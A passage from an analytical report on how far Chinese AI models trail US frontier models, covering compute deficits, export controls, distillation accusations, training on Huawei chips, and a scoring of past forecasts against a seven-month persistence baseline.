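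AI may also be speeding up the leaders' research more than the followers'. Globaia reports that METR, which examined Anthropic from the inside from August to October 2026, found that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. If American software progress rose from 10x to 20x a year while China's stayed at 10x, a tenfold deficit in effective compute would become twentyfold after a year, even if China's share of the world's chips didn't change.

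### Copying, architecture and talent

Copying does less to close the gap between models than it seems to, because a method helps followers catch up only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers built their own within months. DeepSeek's R1 took an estimated 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, about a tenth of a speculative figure for o1. Knowing that something can work saves a follower many failed attempts. But American researchers read Chinese papers too, and a developer that learns of a new method on the day of its release may still need three months to train a model with it. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if copying could replace research.

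Chinese developers have worked hard on architectures that need less compute. Most of their large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of the network for each token (a word or a piece of one). DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token. The model's technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), reports that with a million tokens of context, it needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the memory for earlier text that its predecessor needed. Moonshot attributes a 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 to two new components (Tom's Hardware's *Moonshot releases 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3*). *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that one of them, Attention Residuals, matched a standard design with 20% less training compute in Moonshot's experiments.

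These savings are real, but about a year passed between K2 and K3, and a 2.5-fold improvement in a year is well within the ordinary pace of software progress. Moonshot and DeepSeek also publish their designs, so any American company can adopt what works. The savings help Chinese developers match the frontier's rate of growth more than they help close the gap.

The leading labs probably have an advantage in talent. In Epoch AI's comparison, early-career researchers earn around $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a twofold difference after adjusting for living costs. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Still, Moonshot developed K3 as a company of roughly 300 employees, so a shortage of good researchers can't be its main constraint.

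### Distillation

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, helps only the developer with the weaker model. It takes little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1 into a smaller model, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But even 100 billion is only 0.3% of the 33 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pre-trained V4 Pro, so distillation can't replace pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. It mostly improves the later stages of training.

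Estimates of how much compute distillation saves are poor. Epoch AI cites Olmo 3, an open American model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. Smaller distilled models also retain less of the original model's ability. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, while a model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation makes compute several times as effective, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it.

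American accusations go back to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API (Just Security). OpenAI and Anthropic published reports of large distillation campaigns in February 2026. In April, the White House accused China-based entities of distillation on an "industrial scale" (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The Chinese embassy called the charge "pure slander" (PC Gamer, *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*).

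The most detailed accusation came in September, in a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). It alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (named as Z.AI, its international name) extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests. The companies allegedly reached the models through "transfer stations", gray-market services that pass on requests and hide where they come from. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy.

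That goes further than the details support. The advisory dates DeepSeek's campaign for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models DeepSeek used. The advisory also says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3, so its answers could have shaped the last stage of training but are unlikely to have shaped the pre-training of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model.

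Showing that a company distilled a model also doesn't show that it gained much from doing so. thezvi noted that Moonshot would distill Fable 5 even if it helped only a little, and that K3's estimated capability is exactly on the trend line for earlier Chinese models. If Fable 5's answers had helped a lot, K3 should have been above the line, unless earlier Chinese models had gained just as much from distilling earlier American ones.

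Competitors also benefit from using American models, an effect these estimates rarely include. According to the advisory, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to write and analyze its own software. A company that does this gets some of the same research speedup as the leader for the price of a subscription.

### A few large runs

A country with few chips can still train a good model if one company gets enough of them. Analysts estimate the operations in a pre-training run by multiplying the parameters in use by the number of tokens, and then by 6. For DeepSeek V4 Pro this gives

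6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 10<sup>25</sup> operations

At 40% of its rated 16-bit speed, a typical assumption, an H100 performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. Ten thousand H100s would finish the run in four weeks. They would account for less than half a percent of the computing power available to Chinese developers at the end of 2025, so the national shortage did not prevent anyone from training this model. It did make it harder to run the experiments beforehand and to serve the model afterward.

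A follower can narrow the gap in final training runs by devoting a larger share of its compute to them. If, for example, a leader with ten times as much research compute uses a tenth of it on the final run and the follower uses three tenths, the final runs differ by a factor of only 3.3. This leaves the follower with less compute for experiments, and it still needs more chips each year to keep up. If the compute used in final runs grows fivefold each year, a run that took 10,000 H100s in 2026 would take 250,000 in 2028, three times the estimated capacity of Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia.

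Foreign chips work differently from the other channels because they reduce the compute deficit itself. At the end of 2025, the US had about 15 times as much computing power as China had from domestic chips alone. Including China's imported, smuggled and rented chips lowers that ratio to 5, which shortens the lag by about three and a half months if g is 50 and about six months if g is 10. Some of the best Chinese models may have relied more on foreign chips than these national totals suggest. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300s, which US rules keep from Chinese companies (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Moonshot's own announcement shows only that it ran one benchmark on an H200.

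### What developers go without

Chinese developers say they are short of compute. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said in early 2026 that the company had never had "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had concentrated on research and efficiency instead (Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026)). *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that on December 6 MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave his company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and blamed limited computing power. He also said that a redesign had made the model 55 times as efficient as two months earlier. That figure probably describes running the model on some favorable kind of task, because the shortage would hardly matter if training had become that much more efficient.

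Users notice the shortage first. In 2024 the video company Kuaishou had to limit access to its video generator, and Moonshot warned that its chatbot might run out of computing power at busy times (Fortune (2024)). Moonshot was still short of computing power in 2026, when it stopped selling new consumer subscriptions within three days of K3's launch because requests had nearly filled its cluster, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch* (2026). It planned to resume sales gradually as it added computing power (Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20): Moonshot AI Pauses New Kimi Subscriptions* (2026)).

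DeepSeek charged up to 12 times as much for V4 Pro as for the smaller V4 Flash, citing "constraints in high-end compute capacity". It expected the price to fall once Huawei shipped large numbers of Ascend 950 systems in the second half of the year. But ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* reports that DeepSeek made a steep discount permanent within about a month, before those systems could have arrived. Prices also reflect competition for customers, so they are an unreliable measure of scarcity.

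Publishing a model's weights avoids part of the problem, because companies elsewhere can run the model on their own chips (Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). K3 could spread widely even while Moonshot was turning customers away. But the developer loses some of the revenue that would help pay for its next cluster.

Less is known about how scarcity affects research, because companies rarely describe the experiments they couldn't run. Most compute at AI companies goes to experiments, so a follower that tries to match the leader's final run has to cut back on them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how many known techniques researchers could still have discovered under various compute limits, and concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. The limits that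 might slow it were between a tenth and a hundredth of the compute used by the largest training projects of 2025. A tenfold deficit is at the edge of that range, so it might slow Chinese developers.

A chip shortage probably hurts reinforcement learning more. Most of the work is generating the model's many attempts at each task, which requires the same chips that serve paying users. Distillation can't fully replace it, because a model needs to practice on its own mistakes. Moonshot put much more reinforcement learning into K3.1 Pro and got a substantially stronger model three months after K3. That suggests Moonshot released K3 while more training would still have improved it, although the reason may have been a shortage of time rather than chips.

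Scarcity also limits the size of models. K3 has more total parameters than any earlier open-weight model, but it uses few of them at once. A commenter on thezvi's post estimated that it uses 65 billion at a time and that, even allowing for its efficient design, it is equivalent to a model one-sixth the size of the largest American ones. scaling01 mentions rumors that Anthropic's Mythos has 10 trillion parameters. American companies don't publish these numbers, so the comparison is little more than informed guessing.

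### Moving training to Chinese chips

Running a finished model on Huawei's chips is now routine in China. Training on them is harder, and the best-documented attempt shows why. In mid-2026, a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute used Ascend 910Cs for the post-training of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the stage after pre-training. The cluster had 1,000 chips, according to James (2026) in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. With the publicly available software recipe, the chips did useful computation at only 11.67% of their rated speed. This rose to 34.22% after the team reorganized how the chips shared the work and rewrote many of the low-level programs (*SLAI T-Rex* (2026)).

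The team found that communication between chips took up 52% of the total time. About a quarter of the rest went to sparse attention, which lets V4 look at only the most relevant parts of a long text. Its irregular memory access left the chips' computing units mostly idle. So one method Chinese developers use to save compute on Nvidia's chips loses part of its benefit on Huawei's.

The V4 Pro run described earlier takes four weeks on 10,000 H100s. On 10,000 910Cs, it would take about six weeks at the improved rate and more than four months at the original one. It would probably take longer than either estimate, because a cluster ten times larger than the Shenzhen team's would have more communication and more breakdowns. Still, the threefold gain came entirely from software, so part of the work of switching to Chinese chips is a one-time engineering effort whose results other developers can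 reuse.

The software for serving models is in a similar state. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) explains that the popular program vLLM needs a separate plug-in to run on Ascend chips, and that the plug-in replaces large parts of the original and supports only some of the features available on Nvidia's chips. A Chinese company that switches to Ascend may have to wait for a feature that its American competitors already use.

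Pre-training on Chinese chips has still become more common. In June, Shen wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (2026) that no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips. In July, the delivery company Meituan presented LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model built without Nvidia hardware that beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks, according to Udinmwen's *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks* (2026). In October, iFlytek released the 293-billion-parameter Spark-X2.6 and credited the model's coding gains to work on fully domestic infrastructure (People's Daily Online's *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026)).

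A month later China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, which it had pre-trained on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. Faisal (2026), in *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*, calls it the largest open-weight model trained entirely on Chinese technology. That is probably wrong, because the model has 285 billion parameters and is much smaller than LongCat-2.0. The cluster's rated speed equals that of about 6,200 H100s, enough to pre-train a model like V4 Pro in a few months if the software works well. China Telecom's researchers redesigned the model to suit the 910C (Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026)), which avoided some of the trouble the Shenzhen team had with a design made for other chips.

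Companies can train large models on Chinese chips, but doing so takes extra time and engineering. The best Chinese models in the last set of measurements did not come from the companies that have done this, and nobody has shown that Moonshot or DeepSeek would lose nothing by switching to Chinese chips.

### Did the export controls work?

A week before K3 came out, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese developers were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that after the release Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, argued that the export controls and the huge American investments in data centers both rest on the assumption that computing power determines capability, which K3 seemed to refute.

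A lag of about half a year is what the formula predicts if compute determines capability. At current rates of progress, the US frontier grows tenfold in seven months, so a tenfold deficit puts China about that far behind. People who expected the controls to keep China years behind overestimated the delay a tenfold deficit would cause.

The observed lag also isn't enough to determine what would have happened without controls. Suppose that Chinese companies, if free to buy anything Nvidia sold, would have had a third of the American compute. With g at 50, the lag would have been 3.4 months, so the controls added about three and a half months. If the companies would have bought no more than they did, the controls added nothing. Both cases are consistent with the observed lag of seven months. Anyone who says that the controls worked or failed therefore has to defend a view about what Chinese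 companies would have bought without them, and that can't be inferred from the models.

Controls may also have helped Chinese AI in some ways. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese research shifted toward efficient methods such as compression and cheaper fine-tuning after October 2022. Around major US policy announcements, Chinese developers also made many more copies of open language-model software to work on, while the increase among American developers was less than a tenth as large. These associations don't establish that the controls caused the shift, since interest in cheap, open models was growing anyway and American companies want efficiency too. Even if the controls caused all of it, China would benefit overall only if the extra efficiency outweighed the missing chips.

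The main effect of the chip controls may still be to come. The Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought before the controls, and the weaker versions they bought legally afterward, count for less as the frontier grows. Chip sales are growing 2.5-fold a year, so in two years a fixed stock shrinks to about a sixth of its former size relative to new sales. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the overall compute gap hadn't changed much so far and was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. A stable compute gap would explain the steady lag between models. Zhipu's Tang Jie has said the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening. He has a reason to say so, since Chinese AI companies want more chips and state support. But several companies have made the same complaint even though they are also trying to impress investors, so it deserves some weight.

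Judging the controls only by a country's best model also misses their effect on how many copies of a model the country can run. A country with a tenth of its rival's compute can run far fewer copies, even if its model is just as good. K3's paused subscriptions are better evidence of this effect than its benchmark scores are.

### If access to American models tightens

The US government has started to control models as well as chips. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). The directive wasn't aimed at distillation, but people abroad can't copy a model through its answers if they can't use it.

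The September advisory recommends less drastic steps. It says American companies should look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to users they suspect of distillation. The last measure could ruin a data set without its collector noticing, but it would also give worse answers to honest customers suspected by mistake. Kratsios argued in April that models built on distillation will hold up less well as such defenses improve.

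If distillation makes Chinese compute go three times as far and American companies stopped it completely, the formula implies that the lag would grow by roughly three and a half months with g at 50, or nearly six with g at 10. The real effect would be smaller and slower, because Chinese developers would keep the data they already have and could still distill models that anyone can download. The advisory's list of models that Moonshot distilled includes one of these, gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI can't withdraw. If companies held back only their strongest models, followers could also learn from the next best.

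Hacking offers a partial test of whether blocking answers holds Chinese models back, because Anthropic already blocks answers to advanced hacking questions. The Decoder suggested that this explains why K3 came close to American models in general tests but failed to complete any of the 41 Chrome attacks. That is a reasonable guess, but DeepSeek V4 Pro was also weak at abstract reasoning, which nobody blocks. By December K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on the British institute's simulated networks, a lag of four or five months, compared with K3's overall lag of about five months on Epoch's index. If blocked answers had been a serious obstacle, Chinese models should have been further behind in hacking than in other fields, and on the simulated networks they no longer were.

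## How well did forecasters predict Chinese AI models?

In late 2022 some experts believed the United States was three years or more ahead of China in AI. The lag has since averaged about seven months. Later forecasts were much more accurate, but few beat a persistence forecast, which here assumes that the best Chinese model will stay seven months behind the US frontier.

Comparing the oldest forecasts with persistence is unfair because Epoch AI calculated the seven-month average from models released since 2023, so nobody could have used it in 2022. By January 2025 forecasters had a similar number. That month Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older.

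### From years to months

Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026) dates the three-year estimate to the months when OpenAI released ChatGPT and the US introduced its chip controls. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) puts the earlier gap at up to five years. If the three-year estimate had been right, no Chinese model would have matched the November 2022 ChatGPT until November 2025. That month, Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which outscored GPT-5 on a mathematics contest. The longest lag in Epoch AI's range is 14 months, less than half the three-year estimate.

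Such loose estimates are hard to score, because "ahead" could refer to models, chips or whole industries. Both articles also appeared within a week of Kimi K3's launch in July 2026, when journalists had a reason to recall the longest earlier estimates.

Questions with a deadline and a resolution rule are better evidence. In October 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model* (2024) asked whether a Chinese model would reach the top three of Arena's overall ranking within a year. Its 88 participants' final forecast was 30%. DeepSeek R1 reached third place on January 23, 2025, less than four months after the question was asked. The forecast's Brier score was 0.7² = 0.49, about twice the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored (lower is better). A persistence forecast, which assumes that the seven-month lag would continue, would have done no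 better, since a model that far behind would probably have ranked below the newest models from several American companies.

The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions for the next year, did better that same autumn. It predicted that an open-source alternative would beat OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning benchmarks. R1 did so by tiny margins, such as 79.8% to 79.2% on a mathematics contest, according to the State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*. The report didn't predict that the developer would be Chinese. Persistence, with a seven-month lag from o1's preview in September 2024, would have given a date of April 2025, which was right for the year but three months after R1 arrived.

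### What R1 led people to expect

Nvidia's shares fell about 17% after R1's release. Amodei thought investors had misread it, and gave a calculation to show that DeepSeek's low costs were normal:

1. The cost of reaching a given capability was falling about fourfold a year.
2. V3 was worse than the American models of about a year earlier, by a margin worth perhaps a factor of two in cost.
3. A model that cost an eighth as much to train as those American models would therefore have been on trend.

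DeepSeek reported a training cost of about $6 million for V3, and Amodei put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million, V3 was five times cheaper, a smaller drop than the trend would predict. The fourfold rate of decline was Amodei's guess, and he runs a competitor of DeepSeek. But if he was roughly right, people who took the low cost as proof of a sudden Chinese leap had mainly underestimated how fast costs were falling for everyone.

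Amodei also predicted that the gap in chips between DeepSeek and the major American companies would grow greatly. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia chips, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what those companies had. The gap has grown greatly, judging by an estimate in the Huxiu article *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) that a leading American lab has more than 36 times DeepSeek's compute.

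Amodei foresaw the growing compute deficit, but it affected Chinese models less than he expected. He thought several companies could build good reasoning models only because reinforcement learning was new and still cheap, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone spent more. A year and a half later, Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek were all selling strong reasoning models. DeepSeek was about eight months behind in CAISI's evaluation of V4, about as far behind as before. Anthropic itself now describes Chinese labs as "not far behind" in model intelligence.

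### Parity, by which measure?

In April 2025, Lennart Heim made the opposite forecast in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*. He wrote that China "will likely match U.S. AI model capabilities this year." Heim wanted to prepare American officials for this. He argued that the US should care less about having the best single model than about its roughly tenfold advantage in compute, which would let it run far more AI workers.

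Whether Chinese models caught up depends on the test. In March 2026 Anthropic had the top score on Arena, 1,503, and Alibaba had 1,449, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If Arena scores work like chess ratings, users would prefer Anthropic's model about 58% of the time, which is close to even. But NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in 2025, and that November CAISI reached the same conclusion about K2 Thinking, the best Chinese model at the time. Every model at the top of the ECI was also American. Measured by capability, Heim was too optimistic about China, and a persistence forecast would have been closer.

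The same problem arose with the State of AI Report's October 2025 prediction that a Chinese lab would overtake the American frontier on a major leaderboard. The report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded this a hit because K3 took first place in Arena's web development category in July. But the prediction failed by the report's earlier explanation, which said that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar" and that the result had to last through routine updates of the leaderboard.

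This prediction was one of only two hits among the ten from 2025. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses over its whole history, and finds that its misses more often got the timing wrong than the direction. In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become part of the US–China trade war within a year. This hadn't happened by 2019, but it had by 2022.

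Forecasting platforms avoid disputes like the one over K3 by setting the rule for resolving a question in advance. On March 12, 2025, 32 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 65% chance that a Chinese model would be ahead of all of Anthropic's on Arena at the end of the month (Metaculus' *Will a Chinese model have a higher Arena Score than all Anthropic* (2025)). They gave a 25% chance that one would be ahead of all of Google's (Metaculus' *Will a Chinese model have a higher Arena Score than all Google* (2025)). A Chinese model beat Anthropic's but not Google's, so the Brier scores were 0.12 and 0.06. These scores are good, but the task was easy because, with less than three weeks to go, the forecasters could start from the current ranking and only had to judge whether a new release would change it.

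Traders on the betting site Polymarket were also cautious. In mid-May 2026 they gave about a 2% chance that a Chinese model would be first on Arena by June 30 (Polymarket (2026)), and none was. They gave an 8.5% chance that one would be first on December 31 (Polymarket).

### The swings of 2026

Public opinion about the gap changed direction twice in 2026. Estimates already differed widely in the spring. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* said the gap had shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three months. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent estimated it at three to six months (The Edge Singapore), and on May 1 CAISI estimated the usual American lead at roughly eight months. In June, David Sacks, an investor who has advised the White House on AI, estimated that the US was six to nine months ahead (Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026)).

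The day after K3 launched, Sacks warned that the US was in danger of losing the race. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) notes that he was arguing for light regulation, which a close race makes easier to defend. In another headline, Axios declared that the American lead had been erased. Ryan Fedasiuk wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of six to eight months and reduced the gap to "a matter of weeks" (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce). Within days he also told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

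Investors reacted too, although a sell-off in chip shares had already begun. Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, reported that TSMC fell 7% and SoftBank 9%. Nvidia lost only 1.2%, far less than after R1, while the Chinese company Zhipu fell almost 30%. Investors seem to have worried at least as much about which Chinese company would win as about China catching up with America. A belief that China had caught up would not easily explain why Zhipu fell so much more than Nvidia.

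K3 shortened the measured lag to about five months on the ECI. Based on Kimi K2.6, released in April, the lag on the day before K3's launch would have been about eight to 11 months. But Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, was probably stronger than K2.6, so the lag was already shorter than that, and K3 itself probably reduced it by closer to three months than six. Interconnects lowered its estimate by a similar amount, from 6–9 months to 3–5 months. Fedasiuk's estimate changed by about six months, roughly twice as much.

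By September K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, as newer models from four American companies passed it (ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026)). The blog Noahpinion argued that the US was still winning and had the better models. On November 27 *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models could fall behind by up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

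Nine months is much longer than "a matter of weeks", but only two months longer than persistence predicts. It is also close to the lag that K3 alone would have reached by the time its successor arrived in October, with no change in Chinese progress. Opinions of the lag shifted by more than half a year in each direction, while the measured lag probably moved by about three months.

Reports on the gap between US and Chinese AI added to the confusion by using both percentages and index points. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap averaged 10–15% over the year to mid-2026 and fell to 9% in May and 6% in June (ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). In October China Daily reported 3%. Yet by December 8 no Chinese model was among the top ten on the Artificial Analysis index. The best Chinese model, MiniMax's M4, scored 47, which was 18 points below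 Claude Fable 5.2, compared with a gap of four points in January.

Huxiu attributes part of that change to a new version of the index, which gives 60% of the weight to unpublished questions and 55% to complex agentic tasks. The rest comes from American releases, which raised the top American score by seven points in little more than a month. The top Chinese score rose by one point, so the gap widened from 12 points to 18. At that American pace, 18 points is only about three months of progress. The frontier probably moved more slowly earlier in the year, so the actual lag is longer, but it has not grown nearly as much as the factor of four or five that the points suggest.

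### The forecasts compared with persistence

In June 2026 Elon Musk was asked, in effect, for a persistence forecast, and said that China would "Probably" have a model in the class of Anthropic's Fable 5 in the first quarter of 2027 (Tom's Hardware's *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk*). Fable 5 came out on June 9, so a seven-month lag would put a comparable Chinese model at January 9, 2027. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, replied that it "won't take that long", but his forecast may have differed from persistence by only days.

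ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes Tang's forecast as parity with Mythos before the end of 2026, but it isn't clear which Mythos model he meant. If he meant Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, the persistence forecast is November 7, which makes Tang's cautious. K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos 5, which is stronger than Mythos Preview, on a few simulated networks. That supports Tang's forecast for hacking but doesn't settle whether a Chinese model has reached parity overall.

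| Forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 | Result | Persistence (seven months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China three or more years behind (experts, late 2022) | Lag of 4–14 months since 2023 | Far too long | Much closer, with hindsight |
| 30% chance of a Chinese model in Arena's top three within a year (crowd, October 2024) | Yes, in January 2025 | Too low | Also wrong |
| Open model beats o1 within a year (State of AI Report, 2024) | DeepSeek R1 did in January 2025 | Right | Right, but three months late |
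| Few companies will keep up in reasoning models (Amodei, January 2025) | Several Chinese developers have | Wrong so far | Closer |
| 65% chance of passing Anthropic on Arena (Metaculus, March 2025) | Yes | Right side of 50% | No clear answer |
| 25% chance of passing Google on Arena (Metaculus, March 2025) | No | Right side of 50% | Right |
| China likely to match US models in 2025 (Heim, April 2025) | Nearly on user votes, not on capability tests | Too high on tests | Closer on tests |
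| Chinese lab leads a major leaderboard within a year (State of AI Report, 2025) | First in web development, not overall | Right only if one category counts | Right about the overall ranking |
| 2% chance of a Chinese model leading Arena by June 30, 2026 (Polymarket) | No | Right | Right |
| Fable 5-class Chinese model in early 2027 (Musk, June 2026) | Not yet overall | Open | January 9, 2027 |
| The same, but sooner (Tang, June 2026) | Not yet overall | Open | January 9, 2027 |

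Persistence clearly lost only on the question about Arena's top three. User votes make the gap look small, so forecasting that leaderboard required knowing how Arena's users vote as well as how good the models were. Persistence also doesn't estimate how much a lag varies around its average, which a probability such as 30% is supposed to reflect.

### Two ways to be wrong about a date

A forecast of when a Chinese model will reach a particular level combines two forecasts:

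date China reaches the level = date the US frontier reaches it + lag

Frontier error is a mistake about when the United States reaches a milestone, and lag error is a mistake about how long China takes to follow. The two errors add together, so they can cancel if they are in opposite directions.

Suppose a forecaster had tried to predict when a Chinese model would score 161 on February 5, 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts Opus 4.6 at about 153 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The trend until then was 15.7 points a year, so the frontier would take about six months to gain another eight points and would reach 161 on August 10. Adding a seven-month lag gives March 10, 2027, for a Chinese model.

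Mythos Preview reached about 161 on April 7, 2026, four months ahead of that schedule. If the lag had stayed at seven months, a Chinese model would have reached that score on November 7. But scaling01's trend line for Chinese models doesn't reach 161 until March 7, 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview.

| | US reaches 161 | Lag | China reaches 161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of February 5, 2026 | August 10, 2026 | 7 months | March 10, 2027 |
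| Actual US date, same lag | April 7, 2026 | 7 months | November 7, 2026 |
| Actual US date, scaling01's projection | April 7, 2026 | 11 months | March 7, 2027 |

If scaling01 turns out to be right, the February forecast will be off by only three days, because two errors offset each other: its American date was four months too late and its lag was four months too short. These dates are approximate, since Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with the public ECI that scaling01 used.

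If a Chinese model reached 161 on January 7, 2027, it would be two months earlier than forecast. But China's lag behind the American frontier would be nine months instead of seven, because the American frontier would have moved even more. Many people would still say that the forecaster had underestimated China.

These errors tend to have opposite signs when the US frontier jumps and Chinese developers keep improving at their old rate. The jump brings the American date forward and lengthens the lag by about the same amount. If Chinese developers can quickly copy whatever caused the jump, the lag stays the same and the Chinese date is off by the full error in the American date. R1 was closer to the second case, since it came only four months after OpenAI introduced reasoning models.

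Some forecasts contain no frontier error. Fable 5 already existed when Musk and Tang disagreed about it, so their forecasts depend only on how fast Chinese developers catch up. Questions about who leads a ranking also compare the two countries directly. But a forecast of when a Chinese model will first do a job that no model can do yet depends on both how fast the American frontier advances and how fast Chinese developers catch up. Forecasters of AI in general have a mixed record on how fast the frontier advances.

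Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, most of them with some background in AI, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Their median forecasts for several benchmarks were good. They expected 1.1 on a test of machine learning research, and the best model scored 1.13. On a software benchmark, they expected 88%, and the actual score was 81%. They did worst on hacking contests, where they expected 62% and the best model scored 82%. Some forecasters had thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion.

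The same forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did. They hadn't expected models to give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. Epoch AI notes that in another study, biology experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) also drastically underestimated this kind of help.

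Anyone who shared the low expectations for hacking would have predicted Chinese models with that skill too late, even if they had estimated China's lag behind the United States correctly. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on software in September 2026, five months after the first American model did, which is an ordinary lag. A forecaster surprised by its arrival should first check when they had expected an American model to do the same, because the mistake may have had nothing to do with China.

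## Does the chip record carry over to AI models?

The errors in forecasting Chinese chips give little reason to move forecasts of Chinese AI models in either direction. After Huawei's phone with a 7 nm chip surprised many analysts in 2023, it was reasonable to wonder whether they were also underestimating China's models. But a mistake about chips is evidence about models only if its cause also affects forecasts of models. Few causes of the chip errors do, though most affect forecasts of Chinese compute.

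### Forecasting from similar cases

The usual method for learning from past cases comes from psychology. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the plot is singular information and the usual sales of novels are distributional. Kahneman and Tversky found that people rely mainly on singular information even when they have little of it, and advised forecasters to look at similar cases first. Kahneman later called this approach the outside view.

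*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells an example from Kahneman's work. His team expected to finish writing a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, then tried to recall how long similar teams had taken. About 40% had given up, and the rest had needed seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished after eight years.

Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster picks a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a starting estimate, then finds the distribution of their outcomes and places the new case within it.

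Forecasters usually know something about the new case too. Kahneman and Tversky proposed combining the two kinds of information with a simple formula:

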